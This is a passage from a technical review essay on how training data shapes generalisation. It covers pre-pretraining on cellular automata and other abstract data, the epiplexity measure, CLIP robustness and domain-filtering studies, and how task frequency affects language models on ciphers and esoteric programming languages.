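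These savings suggest that structures other than hierarchy are also useful. Merging lists or removing duplicates requires keeping track of which items have already appeared, which also helps predict text because names and topics recur. This is a plausible account of the computation these tasks share with language, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no explanation from first principles.

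Performance also improved on other tests, but by less. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings to short passages, rose from 27.6% to 28.3%, where guessing would score 25%. A 124-million-parameter code model solved a few simple programming problems, while the baseline solved none in up to 80 attempts.

### Automata with a new rule in every sequence

A model can learn to sort lists with one fixed procedure, but Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, built abstract data in which the procedure keeps changing. Each automaton is a 12-by-12 grid of cells, each in one of ten states. A small neural network with random, untrained weights computes each cell's next state from the cell and its eight neighbours, with slight randomness. Each sequence shows one automaton over successive steps. Every two-by-two block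 of cells is a token, which gives 10,000 possible tokens.

Every sequence has its own randomly chosen network, so the model can predict later grids only by working out the rule from earlier ones. This resembles the regression experiments, in which transformers learned a general method once there were too many training rules to memorise, except that here the supply of new rules is unlimited.

They gave models 164 million tokens of automata before ordinary training. The table shows the resulting perplexity (e raised to the loss) for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. All the first stages used the same number of tokens.

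| First stage | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| Automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| Nested brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| C4 text | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |

On web text, training first on the automata lowered the loss by about 0.06 nats. Training first on ordinary text had no effect there, though it did in the bracket experiments. One possible reason is that Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each method, which may have removed a benefit that depended on the training schedule. The automata still led to 5% lower perplexity than a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of text, about ten times as much.

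The effect on reasoning tests was uneven. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BIG-bench Lite, a set of varied reasoning tasks, success within four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but success on the first attempt fell slightly, from 15.4% to 15.0%. Scores on HumanEval, a programming test, did not reliably improve.

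### How complex the abstract data should be

Because the rules are random, some automata freeze and others look like noise. To sort them, Lee and colleagues compressed each sequence with gzip, a standard file-compression program, and recorded the compressed size as a percentage of the original. A low percentage means the sequence is repetitive.

The best ratio depended on what the model would learn next. For web text it was above 50%, the highest range tested, and for code it was 30 to 40%. The corpora differ in the same direction, with ratios of 60 to 70% for web text and mathematics and 32% for code. Researchers can compute these ratios before training, so the results could have contradicted this version of the match hypothesis. The evidence covers very few target corpora, though, and another result fits the hypothesis less well. Automata with two states produce simpler data than those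 with ten or fifteen, yet adding data from the two-state automata kept improving performance on web text after the gains from the others had levelled off.

The measure also gives pure noise a very high ratio, because noise hardly compresses, even though a model can learn nothing from it. A more useful measure would separate the learnable part of the data from the rest.

### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a measure. The definition assumes an observer with limited computing time. A model P is available to this observer if it is a program that can calculate the probability of any possible dataset, and generate samples, within T steps.

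Next, imagine sending a dataset X to someone by first sending the program P and then using its probabilities to encode the data. The average length of the message, in bits, is

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program and E denotes an average over the datasets that the source could produce. A longer program is worth sending only if it shortens the second part by more than its own extra length. Let P* be the program that makes the total as short as possible within the time limit. Then

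S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can extract. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, whatever still looks random to that observer.

For a string of n random bits, H_T is about n and S_T is close to zero, because a very short program ("every bit is a fair coin") does as well as any other. Both are very small for a string that alternates between 0 and 1, because a short program generates it. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has only k bits of ordinary entropy, because a short program produces all of it from a seed of k bits. But no observer limited to polynomial time can find the pattern, and Finzi and colleagues prove that for such an observer H_T is nearly n and S_T is nearly constant.

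Computation can also create structure. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, fit in a few lines, but running them produces moving objects that collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited time could simulate every cell, but one with limited time does better to learn how the objects behave, which takes a longer program than the one that generated the data. This gives a theoretical reason why a network might learn a great deal from automata with short rules.

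Nobody can search through all programs, so the practical estimate uses neural networks. Storing all of a network's weights would overstate what it has learned, particularly if the network is large and the dataset small. Instead, the simpler of their two methods encodes the training process. The sender and receiver start with identical networks. The sender encodes each token with the current network's probabilities, both networks train on it, and they move on to the next. Tokens early in training cost more than they would with the finished network, and the total extra cost is the estimate:

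S ≈ Σ (ℓᵢ − ℓ_final),

where ℓᵢ is the loss when the network first meets token i and ℓ_final is the loss at the end. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. For a given compute budget, researchers repeat this with different model sizes and amounts of training data and keep the combination with the shortest total message. The second method has a firmer theoretical basis but takes more work. It trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network and adds up the differences between their predictions. The simpler method usually gives larger values, but the two mostly agree on which datasets have more structure.

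A made-up comparison shows how the estimate differs from loss. Three datasets each have a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, so an untrained network starts with a loss of about 9.21 nats on each.

- On random tokens, the loss stays at 9.21 and the area is zero.
- On a simple repeating pattern, the excess loss decays exponentially towards zero with a time constant of 10,000 tokens. The area is 9.21 × 10,000, or about 92,000 nats.
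- On a structured corpus, the loss falls towards 3 nats with a time constant of 10 million tokens. The area is 6.21 × 10 million, or about 62 million nats, which is roughly 11 megabytes.

The repeating pattern ends with the lowest loss, but the structured corpus has by far the highest epiplexity.

Finzi and colleagues report that epiplexity correlates with out-of-distribution performance, and use it to explain why training on text transfers more broadly than training on images. They also report that reordering the same data can increase epiplexity and improve performance on unfamiliar tasks, even though training loss gets worse. This is evidence that training loss alone is not a sufficient guide to generalisation, at least when the order of the data changes.

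They say explicitly that epiplexity doesn't guarantee generalisation to any particular task. It measures how much structure a model extracts, whether or not the task needs that structure. The list-merging data helped with multiplication and ruined sorting, yet it has only one epiplexity for a given observer. Epiplexity would therefore need a second measure, one that compares the data with the task, before it could be used as a measure of match fixed before an experiment.

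### Which parts of the network carry the gain

The two main parts of a transformer layer are attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward part, which then processes each position separately. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept one of these parts after the abstract training stage and reset the other to random values.

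A small transformer trained first on copying lists scored 19% at finding a symbol's partner when it kept all its weights, and 99% when it kept only its attention weights. The copying data had taught the attention layers something useful, but what the other layers had learned interfered. For adding numbers written in reverse, the feed-forward layers mattered more. The researchers also combined the attention layers of one model with the feed-forward layers of another. The resulting network did well on all four tasks they tried, whereas each original model was weak on at least one.

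In the bracket study, Hu and colleagues tested whether a language model keeps using what it learned from brackets. They identified the half of the attention heads (the separate units within attention layers) that mattered most for predicting brackets, trained the whole model on C4, and then disabled the other half. The model predicted text better with only the bracket heads active than with only the other half or a random half.

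The findings conflict for larger models. In the automata experiments, resetting the attention layers hurt performance most, and keeping the feed-forward layers made performance on web text worse. Jiang and colleagues, who used lists as the abstract data, found that attention mattered more for pure code but feed-forward layers mattered more for English. A model that kept only its feed-forward layers needed 42% of the usual C4 text, compared with 55% when it kept everything. Models may learn different things from lists and automata that are both useful for English.

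### Does abstract data merely make training easier?

Random starting weights of the wrong size can slow a network's learning. Preliminary training on any data might fix this, in which case the structure of the abstract data would be irrelevant. Several controls address this possibility.

Shuffling the tokens within each abstract sequence keeps their frequencies but destroys the rule the sequence follows. In the small transformers, this removed the benefit on most tasks. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Jiang and colleagues found that this removed the benefit on every task except sorting, where part of it remained. Shinnick and colleagues found that part of the benefit also remained for language modelling in a small network. Better-sized weights therefore explain some of the gain, including on text.

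In larger models, the simple statistics of the trained weights explain little of the benefit of training first on abstract data. A 400-million-parameter model had a perplexity on web text of 17.83 from a standard random start and 16.32 after training first on automata. Random weights with the same simple statistics as the automata-trained ones gave 17.77, and a hand-designed starting point that imitates the attention patterns of trained transformers gave 17.81. Forcing three attention heads to be as selective as those in a successful small transformer, without the abstract training, did not reproduce that transformer's performance, which suggests that abstract data does more than make attention selective.

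These controls rule out crude versions of the explanation, but a learned procedure can also make training easier. Lee and colleagues looked for copying circuits called induction heads. They set a threshold that about 1% of heads in untrained models would pass, and roughly a fifth of heads in automata-trained models passed it, 22 times as many. A model that starts with these circuits doesn't have to develop them while learning English. It may only reach the same result sooner, in which case its advantage should shrink as ordinary training continues.

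### Larger budgets

The next table shows how much the first stage saved in reaching the same loss on English. The last two savings are converted from reported speed-ups of 1.3 and 1.6 times.

| Study | Parameters | Text tokens | Tokens per parameter | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1 billion | 1.6 billion | 1.6 | 33% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 124 million | 0.66 billion | 5 | 45% |
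| Jiang and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 6.6 billion | 5 | 34% |
| Lee and colleagues | 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 20 | 23% |
| Lee and colleagues | 3 billion | 98 billion | 33 | 38% |

Most of these models trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's 20, so the early savings might not last with longer training. The automata runs are the best evidence that the benefit lasts. On 98 billion tokens of educational web pages, the three-billion-parameter model kept an advantage of about 6% in perplexity throughout training. If the automata data had only given the model a head start equal to a fixed number of tokens, the advantage would have shrunk, because each extra token lowers the loss by less as training goes on.

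The same flattening explains why Lee and colleagues saw the speed-up grow during the run. Using the scaling-law constants that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from a different corpus, a constant 6% advantage in perplexity equals a speed-up of 1.4 times at 10 billion tokens and 2.1 times at 98 billion. The growing speed-up is therefore another measure of the same steady advantage, not separate evidence that the benefit increases. Results across model sizes are mixed. On the educational pages the improvement rose from 4% to 6% between the two sizes, but on general web text it fell from 8.6% at 400 million parameters to 5.8% at three billion.

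These results support the weak form of the match hypothesis in a case where overlapping content can't explain the advantage. They don't support the strong form, because models that skipped the abstract stage reached the same loss with more text. They needed at most about 1.8 times as much, which corresponds to the largest reduction in the table, 45%. Particular skills that average loss barely reflects could require more additional text than this, and none of these experiments used the trillions of tokens that developers use to train the largest models.

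## Image-text models with replaced or filtered training sets

Pre-pretraining adds a short first stage and leaves the main corpus unchanged. In image recognition, researchers have replaced or filtered whole training sets, some with nearly 200 million images, and retrained the model from scratch each time. Most of this work concerns CLIP, a model OpenAI introduced in 2021 that did unusually well on kinds of images that earlier classifiers had failed on.

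CLIP has two networks, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for captions. It trains on pairs of images and captions from the web, and OpenAI's version used 400 million pairs. Training makes the two vectors of a true pair more similar than those of mismatched pairs. To classify an image, a user writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's.

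### Effective robustness

The usual reference test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with about 1.2 million training images. Other test sets use many of the same classes but different pictures. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by repeating the original process, ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings, ImageNet-R contains paintings and other renditions, and ObjectNet shows objects from odd angles against unusual backgrounds. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, whereas CLIP loses about 6.

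Comparing models by their accuracy on sketches alone would be misleading, because a model that is better at ordinary photographs also tends to be better at sketches. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, corrected for this with a measure from earlier work by Taori and colleagues, called effective robustness:

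ρ(f) = acc(f, shifted) − β(acc(f, ordinary))

The function β is a curve fitted to models trained on ImageNet. It predicts such a model's accuracy on shifted images from its accuracy on ordinary photographs, acc(f, ordinary). For example, the curve predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch for a model that scores 68% on ImageNet, so a model that scores 68% on ImageNet and 45% on ImageNet-Sketch has an effective robustness of 45 − 14 = 31 points.

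The measure ρ was an early way to compare models at equal performance on a common reference. If accuracy on ordinary photographs were enough to predict accuracy on sketches, whatever the training data, ρ would be close to zero for every model. Because ρ uses accuracy instead of loss, it tests a related claim rather than the loss-sufficiency claim itself.

### Ruling out causes one by one

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of its robustness: the training set's size, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of captions at test time, and the contrastive loss function, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart.

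They ruled out size by citing earlier experiments, in which training on a random subset of the same data lowered accuracy on both kinds of image but left effective robustness unchanged. To test the role of language, they built a dataset, ImageNet-Captions, by finding the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The two followed roughly the same trend on shifted images, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting training with CLIP's already trained language network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

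Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping a web dataset's images and discarding nearly all its language. They pretrained a network on only the images from YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions mentioned exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

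Varying the test captions in over a hundred ways changed CLIP's effective robustness only as much as mixing its answers with random guesses would. Other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet showed little or no effective robustness. This left the training distribution as the remaining explanation for CLIP's robustness.

Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP was robust because its data was more diverse. Their experiments support the claim that the data made CLIP robust more strongly than the claim that diversity was the reason. They found a difference between data distributions, but they did not vary or measure diversity.

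### Mixing data sources

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) trained CLIP models on six datasets of 5 to 15 million image-text pairs each, drawn from Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, Shutterstock and two broader web crawls. No source was best on every test set. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches and those trained on Reddit did best on ObjectNet, while all six sources were about equal on ImageNet-V2.

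They then trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, a dataset of web images with captions. The mixture's effective robustness fell between those of the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same trend as the mixture of 15 million. Changing the proportions of the two sources moved the trend smoothly from one source's to the other's.

Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simple model of two-class problems. In a training set, the examples of the two classes differ along a direction θ, plus noise. In test set j they differ along a direction θⱼ, and ρⱼ measures how clearly they stand out from the noise. With many examples and many dimensions, a linear classifier's accuracy on test set j is

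acc(j) = Φ(cos(θⱼ, θ) · ρⱼ · c · √n),

where n is the number of training examples, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and c collects everything else about the data and the training method. Comparing two test sets cancels c and n:

Φ⁻¹(acc(2)) / Φ⁻¹(acc(1)) = cos(θ₂, θ) · ρ₂ / (cos(θ₁, θ) · ρ₁)

So the training data affects the ratio only through its direction relative to the two tests. Mixing two training sets averages their directions, and the mixture's ratio falls between the ratios of the two original sets.

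The formula also shows that more data can make up for a partial mismatch. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 and a model gets 84% of ordinary images and 69% of shifted ones right. Four times as much data of the same kind raises these to 98% and 84%. With a ratio of 1, a model that got 84% of ordinary images right would also get 84% of shifted ones right, without the extra data. If the training direction is at right angles to the shifted test's direction, the cosine is zero and no amount of data helps, as the strong form of the match hypothesis predicts. Real networks can learn new features, which this classifier can't, so the arithmetic is only an illustration.

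### Similar images or similar styles

One suspicion was that CLIP had seen the test images during training. LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with only 0.04% for ImageNet's training set.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this by removing the training images most similar to the test images. They started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images. They measured the similarity between images by comparing their vectors from an existing CLIP model. For each test sketch, they found the closest image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was closer to the sketch. This left the test sketches no more similar to the filtered LAION data than to ImageNet's training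 set.

The filtering removed 8.3 million images, and a CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. The same model scored 68.3% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. At that accuracy, the trend for models trained on ImageNet predicts about 14% on sketches, so the deleted images accounted for only about 15% of CLIP's advantage over that trend. On ImageNet-R, a similar deletion of 5.7 million images lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

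Similarity mattered, since the original model got up to 69% of sketches right when LAION contained a near-copy and about 35% when it contained nothing close. But it couldn't explain most of CLIP's performance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggested that the scale and diversity of the training data led CLIP to learn more general features. They also pointed out that many other sketches remained after the deletions. Perhaps CLIP could recognise a sketch of a dog because it had been trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats.

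*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping group, removed the sketches of cats too. In this literature, a domain is a group of images in a common style. The group labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to whether a picture preserved fine texture or simplified it. They then trained classifiers on these labels and used them to sort LAION-200M, with a threshold set for 98% precision on held-out labels. This produced about 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and left out the majority, which were ambiguous. They cleaned the test sets in the same way.

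The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests for four CLIP models, each trained on about 57 million images.

| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

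Training without renditions gave less than half the accuracy on renditions that training on the random sample did, but slightly higher accuracy on photographs. Effective robustness on renditions fell close to that of ImageNet-trained models, while effective robustness on shifted photographs, such as ObjectNet's, did not change.

The two studies seem to contradict each other because they removed different things. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their 2024 classifiers to the 2023 data, they found that even the version filtered against all six test sets still contained at least 11 million clear renditions, more than two thirds of the original number. The 2023 filter had removed the pictures most like each test sketch but left the style well represented.

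The 2024 table may explain why that was enough. An estimated 8 to 14% of the random sample, or 4.5 to 8 million images, were renditions. The model trained on it did almost as well on renditions as the one trained on the mixture with 13 million, though the sample's many ambiguous images probably helped. If the benefit of more renditions levels off this early, deleting a few million out of 16 million should have little effect on performance, provided that the rest still cover the style.

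### Controlled mixtures of domains

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) addressed the remaining question about cats and dogs in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by controlling which classes appeared in which style. They started with ImageNet-Captions, which is mostly photographs, and added images from DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches, and "quickdraw" doodles made of a few lines. They held out 15 classes, including banana, lion and saxophone, in one style at a time, then tested whether CLIP could pick the right class for those pictures from all 345.

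The training sets were kept close to the same size, except the photograph-only set, which was slightly smaller. The table gives accuracy on the held-out classes, averaged over three runs. "Part of the test style" means pictures of the other 330 classes in that style.

| Training data | Clip art | Infographic | Painting | Doodle | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3% | 11.8% | 34.1% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
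| Photographs and all other styles | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
| Photographs and part of the test style | 17.1% | 10.8% | 31.4% | 2.0% | 19.2% |
| Photographs, all other styles and part of the test style | 27.6% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 1.7% | 28.1% |
| The same, with the held-out classes included | 36.6% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 51.5% | 44.3% |

Training on other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, even though the DomainNet data included no sketches. Accuracy rose by 7 points on clip art but did not improve on paintings. The choice of styles mattered as well as their number. Adding clip art and paintings helped most with sketches, while adding infographics and doodles helped little or slightly lowered accuracy. This may explain why mixing web sources did not help in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. Each of their sources already covered several styles, so mixing them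 mostly changed the proportions, whereas Kempf and colleagues started from photographs and added missing styles.

More surprisingly, the third and fourth rows show that training on sketches of 330 other classes did not improve scores on sketches of the 15 held-out classes. Scores were often slightly lower than with no sketches at all, though many of these differences are within the variation between runs. Kempf and colleagues suspected that a model that has seen sketches of only those 330 classes can learn the shortcut that a sketch always shows one of them, and will then avoid the right answer when it sees a sketch of a held-out class, such as a banana.

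To test this, they replaced the sketches with ones from ImageNet-Sketch whose classes were not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy on the held-out sketches rose from 28.1% to 36.9% with the other styles present, and from 19.2% to 27.1% without them. Exposure to a style therefore helped when the familiar classes weren't competing as answers. Some of the earlier failure was a bias in choosing between answers. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this bias from an inability to recognise the object. Ordinary classifiers without language showed the same pattern.

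Combination coverage alone would not have predicted this result, because both sets of sketches left out the same 15 combinations. Even with the better set, accuracy was 7 points lower than for the model whose training data included sketches of the held-out classes. When the researchers gradually added those missing images, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to their number. For doodles, however, the gains shrank as more were added, much like the logarithmic relation that others have reported between a concept's frequency and CLIP's accuracy.

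Kempf and colleagues suggest that their better set of sketches resembles the 2023 filtered data. If so, CLIP did so well with the filtered data by combining familiar objects with a familiar style. They say that other factors still need to be ruled out. One is that the 2023 filter deleted only sketches that were closer to a test image than anything in ImageNet, so some of the relevant combinations, such as dogs drawn as sketches, may have survived.

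### Why doodles fail

A model trained on images in all the other styles and on doodles of 330 classes recognised 50.7% of doodles from those classes but only 1.7% of doodles from the held-out classes. Some of what it learned about doodles did not carry over to the held-out classes.

Kempf and colleagues first blamed the captions, half of which named the style, as in "a doodle of a lion". Naming the style could push the vectors for doodles away from those for other pictures. When they retrained with captions that never named the style, the final vectors for doodles mixed with the rest as they had hoped, but accuracy on the held-out classes fell to 0.7%.

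They next looked at the earlier layers. For each class in each style, they estimated which neurons most affected the model's answer and which earlier neurons fed into those, and treated the result as a circuit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the doodle circuits had an average similarity of 0.218 to those for other styles, compared with an average of 0.268 for the other styles. Doodles also shared fewer important neurons with other pictures and produced less similar patterns of activity in the middle layers.

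The proposed mechanism is that a network generalises to a new pairing of object and style only if it processes that style largely with the circuits it uses for other styles. If it processes doodles separately, what it learned about lions from photographs doesn't help it recognise a doodled lion. Such sharing was observed inside the network. The caption experiment is useful evidence because it shows that similar final vectors are not enough for generalisation. The rest of the evidence is a correlation that depends heavily on one unusual style, and the difference between 0.218 and 0.268 is modest. Nobody forced a network to share its circuits and then checked whether it recognised more doodles.

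### What more images add when the domains are fixed

The image studies count against the simplest version of the match hypothesis, in which a model succeeds because its training set contains near-copies of the test images. They support content frequency when the content is a style, because CLIP needs a reasonable number of drawings in its training set to do well on drawings. Combination coverage also helps, but its effect depends on which other styles the model has seen and which classes fill the gaps.

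Adding images without changing the mix of styles did little to close the gap between photographs and renditions. In the 2024 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models on sets of 4 to 57 million images. At every size, models trained only on natural images were about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as models trained on random LAION samples. The YFCC and LAION mixtures likewise stayed on the same trend when they doubled in size. According to Fang and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers had already found that the network's size and architecture did not affect CLIP's effective robustness.

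Size still helps. On a fixed trend, models with higher accuracy on photographs also have higher accuracy on drawings. The model trained only on natural images still classified 17.8% of renditions correctly on tests with hundreds of classes, far more than guessing would. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. The strong form of the match hypothesis therefore fails for drawings, and doodles come closest to supporting it. The largest set of purely natural images was about a seventh the size of OpenAI's original training set, so the claim that the gap would persist at larger sizes is an extrapolation.

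The most telling test of the rival claim is a pair of models in the 2024 table. One trained only on natural images, and the other had 16 million renditions in their place. They differ by about one point on photographs and by 24 points on renditions, so performance on ordinary images is not enough to predict performance on other kinds when the training data differs. A defender of loss-sufficiency could reply that the reference set was too narrow, because the two models would have scored differently on one that included drawings. Answering that objection requires comparing models with equal loss on a broad common corpus, which researchers have since done with language models.

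## Tracing the performance of finished models back to their training data

Replacing millions of images and retraining a model, as the CLIP studies did, is expensive, and most developers of large language models keep their training data secret, so researchers often have to start from a finished model. They estimate how often, or in what form, something appeared in its training data and check whether the model does better on what appeared more often.

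This method is weak because common things differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency. The web has more pictures of dogs than of wormsnakes, but dogs may also be easier to recognise, and their pictures may have better captions. People also write more about what matters to them, and developers put more effort into getting those things right. Any of these differences could produce a correlation between frequency and accuracy. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by injecting invented tasks at set frequencies, which is impossible once a model has finished training.

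### Counting concepts in captions and images

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to CLIP and to models that generate images from text. "Zero-shot" performance is performance on a task for which the model received no specific training examples. They wanted to know how often the supposedly new concepts in such tests had appeared in training.

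They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, mostly class names such as "goldfish" and nouns from captions. To count a concept, they searched the training captions for it, treating different forms of a word as the same. They also ran a tagging model over the images, because captions often leave out what an image shows. An image-caption pair counted only if the concept appeared in both. In 5 to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and the image had no concept in common.

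Across CLIP models trained on 3 million to 400 million pairs, average accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(frequency)

If b were 10 percentage points, for example, raising accuracy on a concept from 40% to 70% would take a thousand times as many pairs containing it. Scores for the image generators followed a similar trend. The researchers grouped concepts of similar frequency and plotted each group's average, so the results don't show how much scores can differ between two equally common concepts.

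A common concept is also more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images. To control for this, the researchers took a set of 200 million training pairs and used the filtering method of Mayilvahanan and colleagues to delete the 50 million most similar to the test images. Accuracy fell substantially, but the logarithmic trend remained.

That control doesn't account for differences between concepts in ease or quality. Repeating the analysis on several web datasets doesn't help much either, because the same concepts tend to be rare in all of them (concept frequencies in the four CLIP datasets had correlations of 0.63 to 0.97). A concept that is hard for some unrelated reason could therefore fit the trend every time. A better control used 30 million synthetic pairs with a deliberately different mix of concepts, and the trend still appeared. This makes it less likely that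 frequency is just a proxy for some fixed property of each concept. However, image generators also draw rare concepts badly, so the quality of the synthetic images could still depend on how common a concept is on the web.

Model size also mattered. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts and gave it to 40 CLIP models, which scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Among the higher-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as models improved. The theory of Huang and colleagues would predict this, but the models also differed in their training data.

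### Common and rare ciphers

Comparing two equally difficult tasks, one common and one rare, removes much of the ambiguity. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested language models on such pairs in *Embers of Autoregression*. (Autoregression is predicting each token from the ones before it.) Their clearest example is the shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet.

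The same procedure decodes all 25 possible shifts, but people use some far more than others. A shift of 13 is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious first example in an explanation. A shift of 2 has no such common use, and in web text it is about 60 times rarer than a shift of 13.

McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary sentences at each shift, telling them the shift and giving one worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded at least half with a shift of 13 and under 3% with each of the remaining shifts. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift.

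Difficulty can't explain why GPT-4 failed with a shift of 2 but succeeded with shifts of 1 and 3. The frequency of each shift in C4 explains most of the pattern, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents from C4. Another possibility is that a page explaining a cipher teaches a model more than a forum post written in one, a difference that counting occurrences would miss.

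C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order. C4 mentions ascending and descending order for numbers about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% on those tasks. The gap for words was therefore not caused by a general difficulty with reversing an order.

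McCoy and colleagues claimed only the weak form of the match hypothesis, that rare tasks are harder for language models. They expected better prompting to raise the scores.

### How the gap changed in newer models

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a chain of steps before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on o1. On the original test sets, the model did about equally well on the common and rare versions of each task.

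Since scores near 100% can hide a difference, the researchers made two of the tests harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. With ciphers, it handled shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the hidden sentence was probable, but did better with 13 when it was improbable. Even where accuracy was the same, as with forming acronyms from the first or second letters of words, o1 sometimes used far more tokens on the rare version. Frequency therefore still had an effect, though a smaller one than before. Accuracy also depended on the answer, and cipher scores ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least.

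*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested prompting methods on all 25 shifts. The table gives average accuracy when models were simply told to reason step by step.

| Model | Accuracy over all 25 shifts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 98.4% |

A model that could decode only the three common shifts would average at most 12%, so all but the smallest of these models must have decoded some rare ones. The test used 25 words per shift and o3-mini made ten errors in total, so it decoded at least 60% of the words at every shift. The contrast GPT-4 showed in 2023 had therefore nearly disappeared from this test by early 2025, when OpenAI released o3-mini. The test is easier than the original because it uses common seven-letter words instead of whole sentences.

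Results from the three Llama models suggest that size helps with rare shifts, but reasoning training probably helps in another way. A model that writes out each letter's position and moves it along the alphabet turns a rare cipher into a series of familiar steps, so its results could improve without more examples of that cipher in the training data.

Models from 2026 still have trouble with programming languages that are rare in public code. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models the same 80 programming problems in ordinary languages and in five esoteric ones, which people mostly invented as curiosities. GitHub has between 340 and over 60,000 times fewer public projects in each of these esoteric languages than in Python. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the best result was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, even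 though the prompts included documentation. Adding three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

The esoteric languages are not only rare but also hard to write by design. Brainfuck has eight commands, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Scores also don't rise consistently with the number of projects in a language. Models scored better in Befunge-98, which has 86 projects, than in Brainfuck, which has 2,028. Some models solved problems in Shakespeare, which has 11 projects, but none solved any in Whitespace, which has 125. Popularity is an unreliable guide even among ordinary languages. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one Qwen model did slightly better in PHP than in Java, which the benchmark classes as more widely used.

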